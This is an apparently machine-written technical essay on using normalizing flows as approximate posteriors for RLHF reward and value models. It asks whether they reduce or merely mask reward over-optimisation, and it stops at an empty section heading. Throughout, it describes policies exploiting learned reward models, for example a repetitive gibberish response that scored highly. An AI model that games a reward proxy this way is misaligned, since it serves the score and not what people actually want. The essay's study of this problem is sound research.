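# Normalizing flows as approximate posteriors for learned reward and value models: do they reduce over-optimisation or hide it?

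## Reward models, over-optimisation and the case for a posterior

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and estimates, as a single number, how good people would find the response. Developers need one because people can't grade by hand the millions of responses a language model produces during training. Instead, developers collect a limited number of human comparisons, fit the reward model to them, and then adjust the language model until its responses score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

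A learned score is only an estimate, and a system that searches hard for high scores will tend to find the places where the estimate is too high. One defence is to keep a probability distribution over the reward models that fit the comparisons, and to distrust a high score when it varies widely across those models. Nobody can compute that distribution exactly for a neural network, so it has to be approximated. Normalizing flows are a very flexible way to do this. They turn simple random noise into a complicated distribution by passing it through a chain of invertible learned functions. Whether this flexibility protects against over-optimisation depends on what goes wrong when a system exploits a reward model.

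### Learning a score from pairs

The training data consist of triples: a prompt x, a response y⁺ that a rater preferred, and a response y⁻ that the rater turned down. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects such choices to scores:

p(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), with σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

Only the gap between the two scores matters. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Training looks for the network weights θ that make the N observed choices most probable, which is the same as minimising

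L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log σ(r_θ(x, y⁺) − r_θ(x, y⁻))

Because only the gaps between scores matter, the data cannot determine their absolute level, so two networks may agree about every comparison and still give scores that differ by a constant. Mistaking that difference for uncertainty can ruin an uncertainty estimate. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, therefore adds a term to the training loss of its ensembles that pulls scores towards zero.

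In reinforcement learning, a value model predicts the total reward an agent will collect from taking action a in state s onward, Q(s, a) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …], where γ is a discount factor slightly below one. It usually learns from the rewards the environment gives and from its own predictions about later states, not from human comparisons. An agent that always picks the action with the highest predicted value will still favour actions whose values the model overestimates. Researchers tried flows here early. *Randomized Value Functions via Multiplicative Normalizing Flows* (2018) puts a flow-based distribution over the weights of a value network.

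### Over-optimisation

In a typical failed training run, as RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes it, the training reward keeps climbing while evaluations on real tasks peak and then decline. In extreme cases, the output is gibberish. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) includes a response that repeats "quality and quality and ensure compliance" at length. The reward model used in training scored it 7.1, while a larger reward model, closer to human judgement, scored it −0.9.

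Measuring over-optimisation with human raters is expensive, so the standard design avoids them. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They then trained "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, optimised a language model against each proxy, and measured how the gold score changed. In this design, over-optimisation is the regime where the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score stalls or falls.

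They applied pressure in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n is the simpler: draw n responses from the unmodified language model and keep the one with the highest proxy reward. A larger n means more optimisation. To put both methods on one axis, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the optimised distribution of responses has moved from the original one. For best-of-n they took it from a formula:

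KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With natural logarithms, this formula gives about 5.9 at n = 1,000 and about 10 at n = 60,000. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is an upper bound. Its counterexample to the formula being exact is a model with two equally likely outputs. The true divergence for that model never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when repeats among the n samples are very unlikely, which is a fair assumption for long responses but not for yes-or-no answers.

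Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that two curves fitted the gold reward R:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the curve's form after seeing data up to n = 1,000, then tested it at n = 60,000, where it held. Larger proxies had a smaller β and so lost less. Training on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than roughly 2,000 barely beat chance.

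If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent Gaussian noise, selecting on it would partly select for noise. The gold reward would then rise more slowly than the proxy, by a factor of Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)), but it would always rise. Gao and colleagues concluded that something else must cause the fall in gold reward, and they mainly suspected distribution shift. Optimisation pushes responses out of the region that the training pairs covered, and the patterns the proxy learned no longer hold there. In their example, if longer answers were always better in training, the proxy scores longer answers higher even where the extra length doesn't help. This was their interpretation of the curves, and they did not isolate the mechanism in an experiment.

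The models were of the GPT-3 generation, but the phenomenon has outlived them. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train no separate reward model. The most recent follow-up, by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, uses a gold model of 70 billion parameters and asks how the attainable gain depends on the number of comparisons M. In their experiments the peak gold reward grew roughly as the square root of log M. Their theory gives a ceiling on the gain over the unoptimised model,

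gain ≤ s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where s is the standard deviation of the gold reward, K the permitted KL divergence and p the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Doubling the data therefore adds only about 0.7 to the divergence worth spending. The ceiling holds for any use of the comparisons whatever, so a better posterior cannot lift it. (The theory does treat the rewards of different responses as independent, so that a comparison teaches nothing about responses outside it. Real reward models generalise.)

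All experiments of this design are limited by using a gold model in place of a person. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out the mismatch between the labels and what people actually intend.

### Epistemic uncertainty and its posterior

Suppose the true reward gap between two responses is 0.5. Raters will then choose the better one about 62% of the time, and even a perfect reward model could not predict the next label with more confidence than that. This is label noise, and more data will not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty is doubt about the gap itself, due to limited data, and more comparisons do shrink it. For a label Y the two add up:

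Var(Y | x) = Var_θ(E[Y | x, θ]) + E_θ(Var[Y | x, θ])

The first term on the right is the disagreement among plausible reward models about the probability of the label, and the second is the randomness in the label that remains under each model. *RewardUQ* infers that, because the Bradley-Terry model places all the noise in the label, any spread in the reward itself is epistemic.

Over-optimisation can occur without label noise, since the gold reward fell even though Gao and colleagues used noise-free labels. A warning signal therefore has to detect epistemic uncertainty. Checking whether it does is difficult with human labels, because their noise level is unknown. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), Gleave and Irving avoided this problem by training an "oracle" on a full set of human feedback and using it to generate the labels. They then knew every label's true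 probability and could check whether their reward models were most uncertain where they were most wrong.

Bayesian statistics represents epistemic uncertainty as a distribution over the weights. One starts from a prior p(θ), a distribution that says which weights are plausible before any data, very often a Gaussian centred on zero. The likelihood p(D | θ) is the probability that weights θ give to the observed comparisons D, here a product of Bradley-Terry terms. The posterior combines them:

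p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D)

A setting of the weights is more credible the more plausible it was beforehand and the better it predicts the comparisons. The posterior is hard to compute because p(D) is an integral over every possible setting of the weights.

Variational inference avoids the integral by turning the problem into a search. One picks a variational family, a set Q of distributions that are easy to work with, and looks for the member closest to the posterior. A common choice is Q = {q : q(θ) = q₁(θ₁) · q₂(θ₂) · …}, in which every weight varies independently of the others. "Closest" usually means smallest reverse KL divergence:

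KL(q || p) = E_q[log q(θ) − log p(θ | D)]

This is the average, over draws from q, of how much more probable each draw is under q than under the posterior. q is therefore penalised heavily for putting probability where the posterior has almost none, but only lightly for missing a region where the posterior has some. As a result, approximations found this way tend to be too narrow.

The reverse KL still contains the unknown posterior, so in practice one maximises the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

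ELBO(q) = E_q[log p(D | θ)] − KL(q || p(θ))

The ELBO is higher when q predicts the comparisons well and lower when q moves away from the prior. It satisfies log p(D) = ELBO(q) + KL(q || p(θ | D)), and the left side does not depend on q, so raising the ELBO lowers the reverse KL by the same amount. A flow posterior is the q found by maximising the ELBO over a family of flows. The main alternative for reward models is the Laplace approximation, which does not search over q. It finds the peak of the posterior and places a Gaussian there, with a covariance that matches the curvature.

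Calibration is the usual check on the result. A model is calibrated if, among the comparisons where it gives one response an 80% chance, that response wins 80% of the time. The expected calibration error sorts n predictions into bins B₁, B₂ and so on, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) · |observed frequency in B_m − average prediction in B_m|

A low calibration error is weaker evidence than it appears. *RewardUQ* correctly scores each pair in both orders, so a model that answers 50% to everything has an error of exactly zero. The average also covers only responses in the test set, while optimising hard for high scores leads to responses outside it.

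### Two errors

Two kinds of error separate an approximate posterior from the true reward. Approximation error is the gap between the approximate posterior and the exact one. Model error is the gap between what the exact posterior implies and the true reward, and it comes from a wrong prior, a wrong likelihood, missing features or unrepresentative data. A more flexible variational family can reduce approximation error but not model error, because it only brings the approximation closer to the exact posterior of the same faulty model.

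Suppose the reward model in the length example is linear in length, and comparisons between short answers put the benefit at 1 point per hundred words, give or take 0.1. Under the exact posterior, an answer of 2,000 words scores 20, give or take 2. The uncertainty grows with length, but so does the score, and subtracting a standard deviation or two still leaves the longest answer ranked first. If people in fact tire after 500 words, this posterior does not reflect it.

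Wang and Blei (2019), in *Variational Bayes under Model Misspecification*, made a similar division precise for predictions of new data. They proved that as data accumulate the approximation part vanishes and the part due to the wrong model comes to dominate. They add that under a wrong model neither the approximate nor the exact posterior is reliable for quantifying uncertainty. The theorem is about the limit of plentiful data, and it assumes that a single best setting of the parameters exists. Neither condition fits a large network with a few thousand comparisons, so approximation error may well matter there. (The vocabulary varies. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, use "approximation error" for the distance between the best available network and the truth, which in the terms above is model error.)

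In one step of their proof, Aouad and colleagues take as proxy the exact posterior mean of each response's reward under a correct model. The average gold reward of the responses a policy chooses then equals their average proxy reward, whatever the policy. Over-optimisation in that setting therefore requires either a score that is not the exact posterior mean or a posterior that comes from the wrong model. A single trained network, the usual proxy, may have both problems.

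Flows can also be used to change the model itself, rather than to approximate its posterior. *Priors Matter* (2025) fits tiny flows, with 11 parameters each, to the weights of value networks and to their prediction errors. The aim is to reduce model error by building better priors and likelihoods.

### The argument for flow posteriors

The case for using flows against over-optimisation needs four premises:

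1. The responses that exploit a reward model lie where the comparisons leave the reward uncertain.
2. The exact posterior is wide at those responses.
3. Gaussian approximations distort that width.
4. Flows remove the distortion.

An uncertainty penalty is a deduction from the score that grows with the spread. If all four assumptions hold and a flow supplies the spread, the penalty will fall on the responses it should.

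Yang and colleagues argue that because reward models are accurate near their training data, falsely high scores should lie mostly far from it, where a Bayesian reward model signals more uncertainty. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) starts from a similar premise, that best-of-n is open to exploitation when the learned reward matches the true one only on typical samples. Both arguments are plausible, but distance from the data and posterior uncertainty are different properties, and in the length example one occurs without the other.

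Rezende and Mohamed (2015), in *Variational Inference with Normalizing Flows*, argued that restricting approximate posteriors to simple families significantly harms the quality of inference, and proposed flows instead. For rewards, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, give an example in which eight of ten reward models score a suspect response high and two score it low. A strong enough penalty based on a Gaussian with the same mean and variance can push the response's score below the lowest of the ten, which no weighted average of the ten could do. The Gaussian makes the penalty too cautious here, so correcting the error would make the penalty more lenient. Hahami and colleagues also stress that a pessimistic score is "only as informative as the posterior" behind it. In their discussion they suggest flows as a possible replacement for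 ensembles and Gaussian heads, but they report no experiments on this.

Each premise can fail on its own. A flow is unnecessary if Gaussians turn out to be good enough. If the exact posterior is narrow in the wrong places, a flow will reproduce that error more accurately than a Gaussian would. Here, a flow posterior *reduces* over-optimisation if the gold reward improves at equal optimisation, for instance at the same n in best-of-n. Optimisation must be equal because stopping sooner also avoids the fall in gold reward. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty during reinforcement learning acted just like early stopping and did not improve the gold reward at a given divergence. A flow posterior *hides* over-optimisation if the reported uncertainty falls while the true error does not. The same flow could reduce over-optimisation at n = 16 and hide it at n = 10,000.

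## How a normalizing flow becomes an approximate posterior

A flow passes noise u, usually a vector of independent standard Gaussians, through T, a chain of invertible functions. The output θ = T(u) is a set of weights, so each draw of u gives one reward model. Maximising the ELBO requires the probability density of each sampled θ, which the change-of-variables formula gives.

### Change of variables

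Take a single weight and an increasing function T. Noise that falls between u and u + du comes out between θ and θ + dθ, where dθ = T′(u) du. The map moves probability around without creating or destroying any, so q(θ) dθ = q₀(u) du, where q₀ is the density of the noise. Dividing by dθ gives

q(θ) = q₀(u) / T′(u), with u = T⁻¹(θ)

Where T stretches the line the density thins out, and where T squeezes it the density piles up.

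For example, the map T(u) = u + 0.5·eᵘ leaves the Gaussian nearly unchanged where u is very negative, because the second term almost vanishes there. Where u is positive, it stretches the Gaussian more and more as u increases.

| u | θ = T(u) | stretch T′(u) | density of u | density of θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1.93 | 1.07 | 0.054 | 0.051 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.399 | 0.266 |
| 2 | 5.69 | 4.69 | 0.054 | 0.012 |

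The new density has a median of 0.5, a mean of 0.82 and a long right tail. About 2.3% of draws fall below −1.93 and 2.3% fall above 5.69. A Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation would put 7.9% below the lower point and 0.6% above the upper one. If θ were the reward per unit of some feature and this skewed density were its true posterior, the Gaussian would understate the chance that θ exceeds 5.69 by a factor of more than three.

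With D weights, the derivative becomes the Jacobian J_T, the D × D matrix of partial derivatives of each output with respect to each input. The stretch factor becomes the absolute value of its determinant, which, as Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) explain in their review *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference*, is the factor by which T changes the volume of a small region. In logarithms:

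log q(θ) = log q₀(u) − log |det J_T(u)|

A chain of invertible maps is invertible, and the log-determinants of the maps' Jacobians add up, so we can build a complicated T from simple layers and still compute the density exactly. "Flow" refers to the path samples take through the chain, and "normalizing" refers to the inverse, which turns samples of θ back into standard normal noise.

In principle, a flow can represent almost any posterior. Papamakarios and colleagues show that an invertible map exists between any two densities that are positive everywhere and have differentiable conditional probabilities. Their proof builds the map one coordinate at a time, but they note that this existence result gives no guarantees about how a flow behaves in practice.

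### Layers with a cheap determinant

Computing the determinant of a general D × D matrix takes on the order of D³ operations. With 4,096 weights, that is about 69 billion operations for each layer and each draw. Flow designers therefore restrict each layer to a form whose determinant takes only about D operations.

Rezende and Mohamed proposed two such forms. A planar layer is

z′ = z + a · tanh(w·z + b)

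where a and w are learned vectors and b is a learned number. The layer pushes every point in the same direction a, by an amount that depends only on the single number w·z + b. Its Jacobian is the identity matrix plus the product of one column and one row, and for such a matrix the determinant reduces to

det J = 1 + (a·w) · (1 − tanh²(w·z + b))

Computing the determinant takes two dot products. Since the last bracket lies between 0 and 1, the determinant is positive whenever a·w > −1. Rezende and Mohamed adjust a during training to satisfy this condition, which keeps the layer invertible.

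A radial layer expands or contracts space around a learned centre c:

z′ = z + β(z − c) / (α + r), with r the distance from z to c

By symmetry, a small region around z stretches by one factor along the line to the centre and by another factor in each of the D − 1 directions at right angles to it. The determinant is therefore the product of the first factor and the (D − 1)th power of the second:

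det J = [1 + β/(α + r)]^(D−1) · [1 + αβ/(α + r)²]

Here α must be positive and β greater than −α. Two layers of either kind can turn a round Gaussian into a density with two peaks. Planar layers are weak in high dimensions. Kingma, Salimans and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Variational Inference with Inverse Autoregressive Flow*, pointed out that all the information in a planar layer passes through a single number, so capturing dependencies among many variables takes a long chain of layers.

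Coupling layers avoid this bottleneck. Dinh, Sohl-Dickstein and Bengio (2016) introduced the best-known version, called RealNVP, in *Density Estimation Using Real NVP*. It splits the vector into two parts, leaves z₁ alone, and rescales and shifts z₂ by amounts that depend on z₁:

z₁′ = z₁

z₂′ = z₂ · exp(s(z₁)) + t(z₁)

The functions s and t are neural networks. Since z₁′ does not depend on z₂, the Jacobian is triangular. Its determinant is the product of its diagonal entries, so the log-determinant is the sum of the outputs of s. The derivatives of s and t lie off the diagonal and do not affect the determinant, so both networks can be as deep as one likes. The inverse is equally easy to compute, because the layer leaves z₁ unchanged and s and t can be evaluated on it again. The next layer swaps the roles of the two parts so that every coordinate is transformed.

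Even with only two weights, a coupling layer can produce shapes that a Gaussian cannot, since a Gaussian's contours are always ellipses. With s = 0 and t(z₁) = z₁², the layer bends a round cloud of points into a banana. With s(z₁) = z₁ and t = 0, it turns the cloud into a funnel, where the second weight has a standard deviation of 0.14 when the first is −2 and 7.4 when the first is 2. A decade after RealNVP, *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026), a mathematical primer, still presents coupling layers as one of the most practical ways to build expressive flows.

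Inverse autoregressive flow, the design Kingma and colleagues proposed, goes further and lets each coordinate depend on all the earlier ones:

zᵢ′ = μᵢ(z₁, …, zᵢ₋₁) + σᵢ(z₁, …, zᵢ₋₁) · zᵢ

The Jacobian is again triangular, with the σᵢ on its diagonal, so the log-determinant is the sum of log σᵢ. All the inputs are known at the start, so one network pass can compute every output in parallel. When σ is constant and μ is linear, a single layer turns independent Gaussian noise into a Gaussian with any covariance. This kind of flow therefore includes the usual Gaussian approximations as special cases.

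Inverse autoregressive flow is slow to evaluate the density of a point it did not generate, because it has to recover z₁ first, then z₂, and so on, which takes D passes. *Masked Autoregressive Flow for Density Estimation* (2017) presents a flow that needs one pass to evaluate a density and D to draw a sample, and notes that RealNVP needs only one for either. Variational inference evaluates the density only at the flow's own samples, so training avoids inverse autoregressive flow's slow computation. Evaluating the flow's density later at samples from another method requires it.

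Each layer of RealNVP or inverse autoregressive flow only scales and shifts its inputs, so after one layer on Gaussian noise, every coordinate is still Gaussian once the earlier ones are fixed. The banana and the funnel both have this property, but other shapes require several layers. When Papamakarios and colleagues wrote their review, nobody knew whether a stack of such autoregressive layers could approximate every density. Replacing the scale-and-shift with a more flexible increasing function, such as a spline, removes this restriction on a single layer.

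### One training step

Substituting the density formula into the ELBO gives an average over the noise:

ELBO = E_u[log p(D | θ) + log p(θ) + log |det J_T(u)| − log q₀(u)], with θ = T(u)

The last term does not depend on the flow's parameters φ, so we can ignore it during training. One update for a reward model then goes as follows.

1. Draw a noise vector u.
2. Pass it through the layers to get the weights θ, adding up the log-determinants on the way.
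3. Load θ into the reward model, score a batch of B comparisons, and sum log σ(r_θ(x, y⁺) − r_θ(x, y⁻)). Multiply by N/B so that the batch stands for all N comparisons.
4. Add the log prior density of θ.
5. Add the log-determinant.
6. Compute the gradient of the total with respect to φ and move φ a small step uphill.

The gradient can pass through step 2 because all the randomness is in u, and θ is a smooth function of u and φ. These steps don't require the inverse of T or the intractable p(D).

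The log-determinant keeps the distribution from collapsing. Without it, the best T would map all noise to the single most probable set of weights. As T squeezes the noise towards a point, the log-determinant falls without limit, so training settles where further squeezing would lower the log-determinant by more than it would improve the fit.

The three terms can be computed for the skewed example above, T(u) = u + c·eᵘ, where c is the only parameter and is currently 0.5. The reward is θ times some feature, the prior on θ is a standard Gaussian, and the data are one comparison in which raters preferred the response with one more unit of the feature. A draw of u = 0.5 gives θ = 1.32. The likelihood contributes 0.35 to the gradient for c, since a larger θ would predict the comparison better. The prior contributes −2.18, since θ is already far from the prior mean of zero, and the log-determinant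 contributes 0.90, since a larger c spreads the draws out. The total is −0.93, so the update lowers c and makes the distribution less skewed. With ten such comparisons, the likelihood would contribute 3.46, and the same draw would raise c.

A single draw gives a noisy but unbiased gradient, and Rezende and Mohamed used one draw per data point in each update. They also got better results by multiplying the likelihood and prior terms by a factor that rose from 0.01 to 1 over the first 10,000 updates, which lets the distribution spread out before the data narrow it. In their experiments, they inferred hidden variables behind images rather than network weights. Each image had its own posterior, so they used a second network to set the flow's parameters for each one. A reward model doesn't need the second network because it has one posterior over one set of weights.

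Once training ends, we can estimate uncertainty by drawing, say, 20 sets of weights, scoring the response under each, and taking the average and spread of the scores.

### Why the flow cannot cover every weight

An invertible map has as many inputs as outputs, so a flow over all the weights of a reward model with 7 billion parameters must carry 7 billion coordinates through every layer. A planar layer has two vectors of that length. Ten planar layers would therefore add 140 billion parameters, twenty times the size of the model, and each layer would still move the weight vector along a single direction. A coupling layer needs even more parameters. If its networks s and t share one hidden layer of only 100 units, it needs about a trillion parameters to read one half of the weights and adjust the other half.

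A flow over all weights also rules out a useful shortcut called local reparametrisation. If the weights of a layer are independent Gaussians, each output of that layer is Gaussian too, with a mean and variance that are easy to compute. Training can then sample the outputs directly, with fresh noise for every example in a batch, which makes the gradients much less noisy. A general flow has no such formula for the outputs, so an implementation must either generate a full set of weights for each example or share one draw across the batch.

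Two workarounds keep the flow small. Multiplicative normalizing flows spread uncertainty over the whole network but apply the flow to only a few numbers per layer. In last-layer refinement, the flow fully determines the distribution of a few weights, and all the others are fixed.

### Multiplicative normalizing flows

Louizos and Welling (2017) proposed the first of these in *Multiplicative Normalizing Flows for Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*. Consider a layer whose weight matrix W has an entry W_ij from input i to output j. Their approximate posterior draws the weights in two stages:

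z ~ q(z), a flow over a vector with one entry per input

W_ij ~ N(zᵢ μ_ij, σ_ij²), independently for each entry once z is known

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the flow acts on 4,096 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Given z, the weights are independent Gaussians, so local reparametrisation works again. The layer multiplies each input by its zᵢ, computes the mean and variance of each output, and samples the outputs.

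Averaging over z gives a distribution over W that is far from Gaussian. If the flow makes z₇ close to either 0 or 1, all the weights leaving input 7 switch on and off together, and the posterior has two peaks, one for models that use that input and one for models that ignore it. But within a layer the flow can only rescale whole rows of means, so it cannot represent a curved trade-off between two weights from the same input. Louizos and Welling also tried letting z change the variances, but in a pilot study training tended to get stuck in poor solutions.

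The price of the construction is that the density of W no longer has a formula. It is an integral over every z that could have produced W,

q(W) = ∫ q(W | z) q(z) dz

and the ELBO needs its logarithm. The way round this is an auxiliary distribution r(z | W), a learned guess at which z lay behind a given W. By the rules of conditional probability,

log q(W) = log q(W | z) + log q(z) − log q(z | W)

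The first two terms on the right are easy to compute, and the last is not. Replacing q(z | W) with the guess r(z | W) gives an objective that contains only computable terms:

L = E[log p(D | W) + log p(W) + log r(z | W) − log q(W | z) − log q(z)]

The replacement can only lower the value. The exact relation is

log p(D) = L + KL(q(W) || p(W | D)) + E_W[KL(q(z | W) || r(z | W))]

The middle term on the right is the approximation error, which training is supposed to shrink. The last term is the error of the guess, and it makes L a looser bound than the ordinary ELBO. Louizos and Welling argue that the extra flexibility of q(W) can more than compensate for the looser bound. To keep the guess accurate, they build r from a second flow, which starts from a Gaussian whose mean and variance depend on a summary of W.

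Because the bound is looser, training can raise L by making z easier to guess, which simplifies the posterior without necessarily bringing it closer to the exact one. A comparison with a plain Gaussian is also conclusive only if L is higher than the Gaussian's ELBO on the same model and data. In that case the flow posterior is closer to the exact one in reverse KL, because its true ELBO is at least L. A lower L may be due to either a worse posterior or a poor guess of z.

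With a standard Gaussian prior, part of the objective has a closed form:

KL(q(W | z) || p(W)) = ½ Σ (σ_ij² + zᵢ² μ_ij² − 1 − log σ_ij²)

The paper prints this expression with the wrong sign, which matters to anyone implementing it from the text. For the flow on z, Louizos and Welling use RealNVP layers that update a random half of the coordinates at a time. They also found it helpful to cap the standard deviations σ_ij when computing the likelihood, although this adds a small bias and loosens the bound further. *Randomized Value Functions via Multiplicative Normalizing Flows* later applied the same construction to value networks.

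### Last-layer refinement

Kristiadi, Eschenhagen and Hennig (2022), in *Posterior Refinement Improves Sample Efficiency in Bayesian Neural Networks*, take a network that somebody has already trained and add the flow afterwards. Their procedure starts from a Gaussian instead of from pure noise:

1. Train the network in the usual way and freeze everything except the final linear layer.
2. Fit a Laplace approximation N(m, Σ) to the posterior over that layer's weights.
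3. Draw θ₀ from this Gaussian and pass it through a short flow F to get θ = F(θ₀).
4. Train only the flow, by maximising the ELBO.

The refined density follows from the same change of variables as before, with the Laplace Gaussian in place of q₀:

q(θ) = N(θ₀ | m, Σ) / |det J_F(θ₀)|, with θ₀ = F⁻¹(θ)

The Gaussian stays fixed, so the training step is the same as above except for the source of noise. F needs fewer layers because it only has to learn how the posterior differs from this Gaussian, for example if it is skewed, and can stay close to the identity if the posterior is Gaussian. In their image-classification tests, a flow that started from a standard Gaussian needed about ten layers to predict as well as a refined posterior with five, and going from five to ten layers added 53% to the training time. They used radial layers, trained for 20 passes through the data, and reported about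 3.4 seconds per pass for a five-layer flow on a consumer graphics card.

A reward model's final layer is even smaller, because it usually produces one number instead of a score for each of many classes. If the frozen network h turns a prompt and response into 4,096 features, then r_θ(x, y) = θ·h(x, y) and the posterior has 4,096 dimensions. Five radial layers add about 20,000 parameters, far fewer than the 16.8 million entries in the covariance matrix Σ of the Laplace approximation. The features of every training response can be computed once and stored, and evaluating each draw of θ then takes one dot product per response.

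With a Gaussian posterior over the last layer, the mean and variance of a reward have exact formulas, but after refinement both have to be estimated from samples. The target is still the posterior over θ given the frozen features, so even a perfect flow leaves out uncertainty about whether those features are the right ones. Kristiadi and colleagues say that the method is too computationally demanding to apply to all the layers of a large network, and suggest refining only a subspace or a pruned set of the weights.

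### Other uses of flows

Researchers use flows for many purposes in work on rewards and values, and most of these uses don't measure epistemic uncertainty. You can tell the uses apart by what a single draw from the flow is, which for a flow posterior is a set of weights.

Dinh and colleagues trained RealNVP on photographs by maximum likelihood, so each draw from the flow is an image, and the spread of the draws reflects how varied photographs are. A flow fitted to the responses in a preference dataset would likewise show which new responses are unusual, but this measures their distance from the data rather than posterior uncertainty.

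In robotics and other control problems, a sample from the flow is often an action. A flow used as a policy can put probability on two quite different good actions, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, whereas a Gaussian policy would centre between them and hit the obstacle. The flow's spread describes how varied the agent's behaviour is.

Flow-matching models of returns are the easiest to confuse with a flow posterior, because they are part of a value model and output a variance. Flow matching trains a network to predict a velocity at every point and time, and sampling moves noise along those velocities until it follows the target distribution. An ordinary value model predicts only the average total reward after taking an action in a state. *Value Flows* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses flow matching to model the whole distribution of that total, so each sample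 is one possible return.

Suppose a slot machine pays 0 or 100 with equal probability. After a million plays, a good return model has a standard deviation of 50, because the next payout really is that uncertain, while a posterior over the average payout has shrunk to a standard deviation of about 0.05. After only two plays that both paid 0, a return model fitted to them may show almost no spread, but the posterior should still be wide. An uncertainty penalty based on the return model would therefore be large for a well-understood gamble and small for an action the agent has hardly tried.

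In *Value Flows*, Dong and colleagues describe the return variance as randomness in the environment and list separating it from epistemic uncertainty as an open problem. In *FlowCritic*, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2025) interpret the spread more loosely, as a "noise level" that also reflects how familiar a state is. But their training loss only fits the flow to sampled returns, and no term in it widens the distribution where data are scarce. The two methods also use the spread in opposite ways. Value Flows gives more weight in training to transitions with high return variance, which it treats as needing finer predictions, while FlowCritic gives less weight to states whose returns vary widely relative to their mean, which it treats as unreliable.

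Some image generators are also flow-matching models, and developers tune them against learned rewards for image quality. Here the flow is the model being optimised, so it may exploit the reward model and does nothing to prevent over-optimisation.

*Preferential Normalizing Flows* (Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami, 2024) is the most closely related work because it learns a flow from comparisons. An expert compares or ranks items by how probable they seem, and the method looks for a density over items that explains the choices. The log-density serves as the reward, and in the model the expert picks the item with the highest log-density plus random noise. Because a density must integrate to one, this fixes the arbitrary additive constant that Bradley-Terry scores leave open, but the scale of the noise still has to be assumed.

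A draw from this flow is an item, however, and the flow is a single best estimate. Mikkola and colleagues found that, with only ten rankings, an unconstrained flow tends either to collapse onto a few points or to put probability far from all the data. They fix this with a prior on the log-density, and find the most probable function given the prior and the data. The resulting density is wide if the expert finds many items plausible, and it would stay just as wide after a million comparisons. Representing uncertainty about the expert's beliefs would require a distribution over such flows.

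## What flexible posteriors have gained in Bayesian regression and neural networks

A flow posterior can help only where the exact posterior has a shape that simpler families cannot represent. In linear regression the exact posterior has a formula, so we can see when that happens.

### A regression where a flow adds nothing

Suppose N outcomes follow yₙ = θ·xₙ + noise, where the noise is Gaussian with a known variance σ², and each weight has a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance τ². Up to a constant, the log posterior is

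log p(θ | D) = −(1/2σ²) Σ (yₙ − θ·xₙ)² − (1/2τ²) |θ|²

Both terms are quadratic in θ, and a density with a quadratic logarithm is Gaussian. Completing the square gives its covariance S and mean m, where X is the matrix with the inputs as rows:

S = (XᵀX/σ² + I/τ²)⁻¹, m = S Xᵀy/σ²

The Laplace approximation gives exactly this answer, so a flow that starts from it has nothing to correct.

A mean-field Gaussian, which treats every weight as independent, can be badly wrong even when the exact posterior is Gaussian. Suppose two weights each have a posterior standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is −0.9, as happens when two features nearly always rise together in the data. The mean-field Gaussian with the smallest reverse KL gives each weight a variance of only 0.19. If one feature rises by one unit and the other falls by one unit, which the data rarely contain, the exact variance of the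 resulting change in the prediction is 3.8, but the mean-field variance is 0.38. A Gaussian with a full covariance matrix removes this error without a flow. So when a flow beats a mean-field Gaussian, the gain may come from modelling correlations between weights rather than from a non-Gaussian shape.

Fairly small changes to the model make the posterior non-Gaussian. If the noise variance is also unknown, then under flat priors on the weights and on log σ, each weight follows a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails. With 10 observations and 5 weights, a weight has a 3% chance of lying more than three scale units from its centre, against 0.27% for a Gaussian. With 105 observations, the chance falls to 0.34%. Sparse priors, under which most weights are likely to be exactly zero, can produce several peaks. For example, if two features are near duplicates, the data may support using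 either one but not both. A logistic likelihood, such as Bradley-Terry, skews the posterior because its logarithm falls steeply where the weights contradict the labels and flattens where they agree.

Hidden layers change the shape most. In a network that computes w₂·w₁·x, the data can only determine the product w₁w₂, so the posterior runs along a curve. Swapping two hidden units also leaves the function unchanged, which means that a layer of 50 units gives every solution about 3 × 10⁶⁴ equivalent copies. (An approximation can ignore the copies at no cost, since they all make the same predictions. Peaks that correspond to different functions are another matter.)

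### Flows on other regression posteriors

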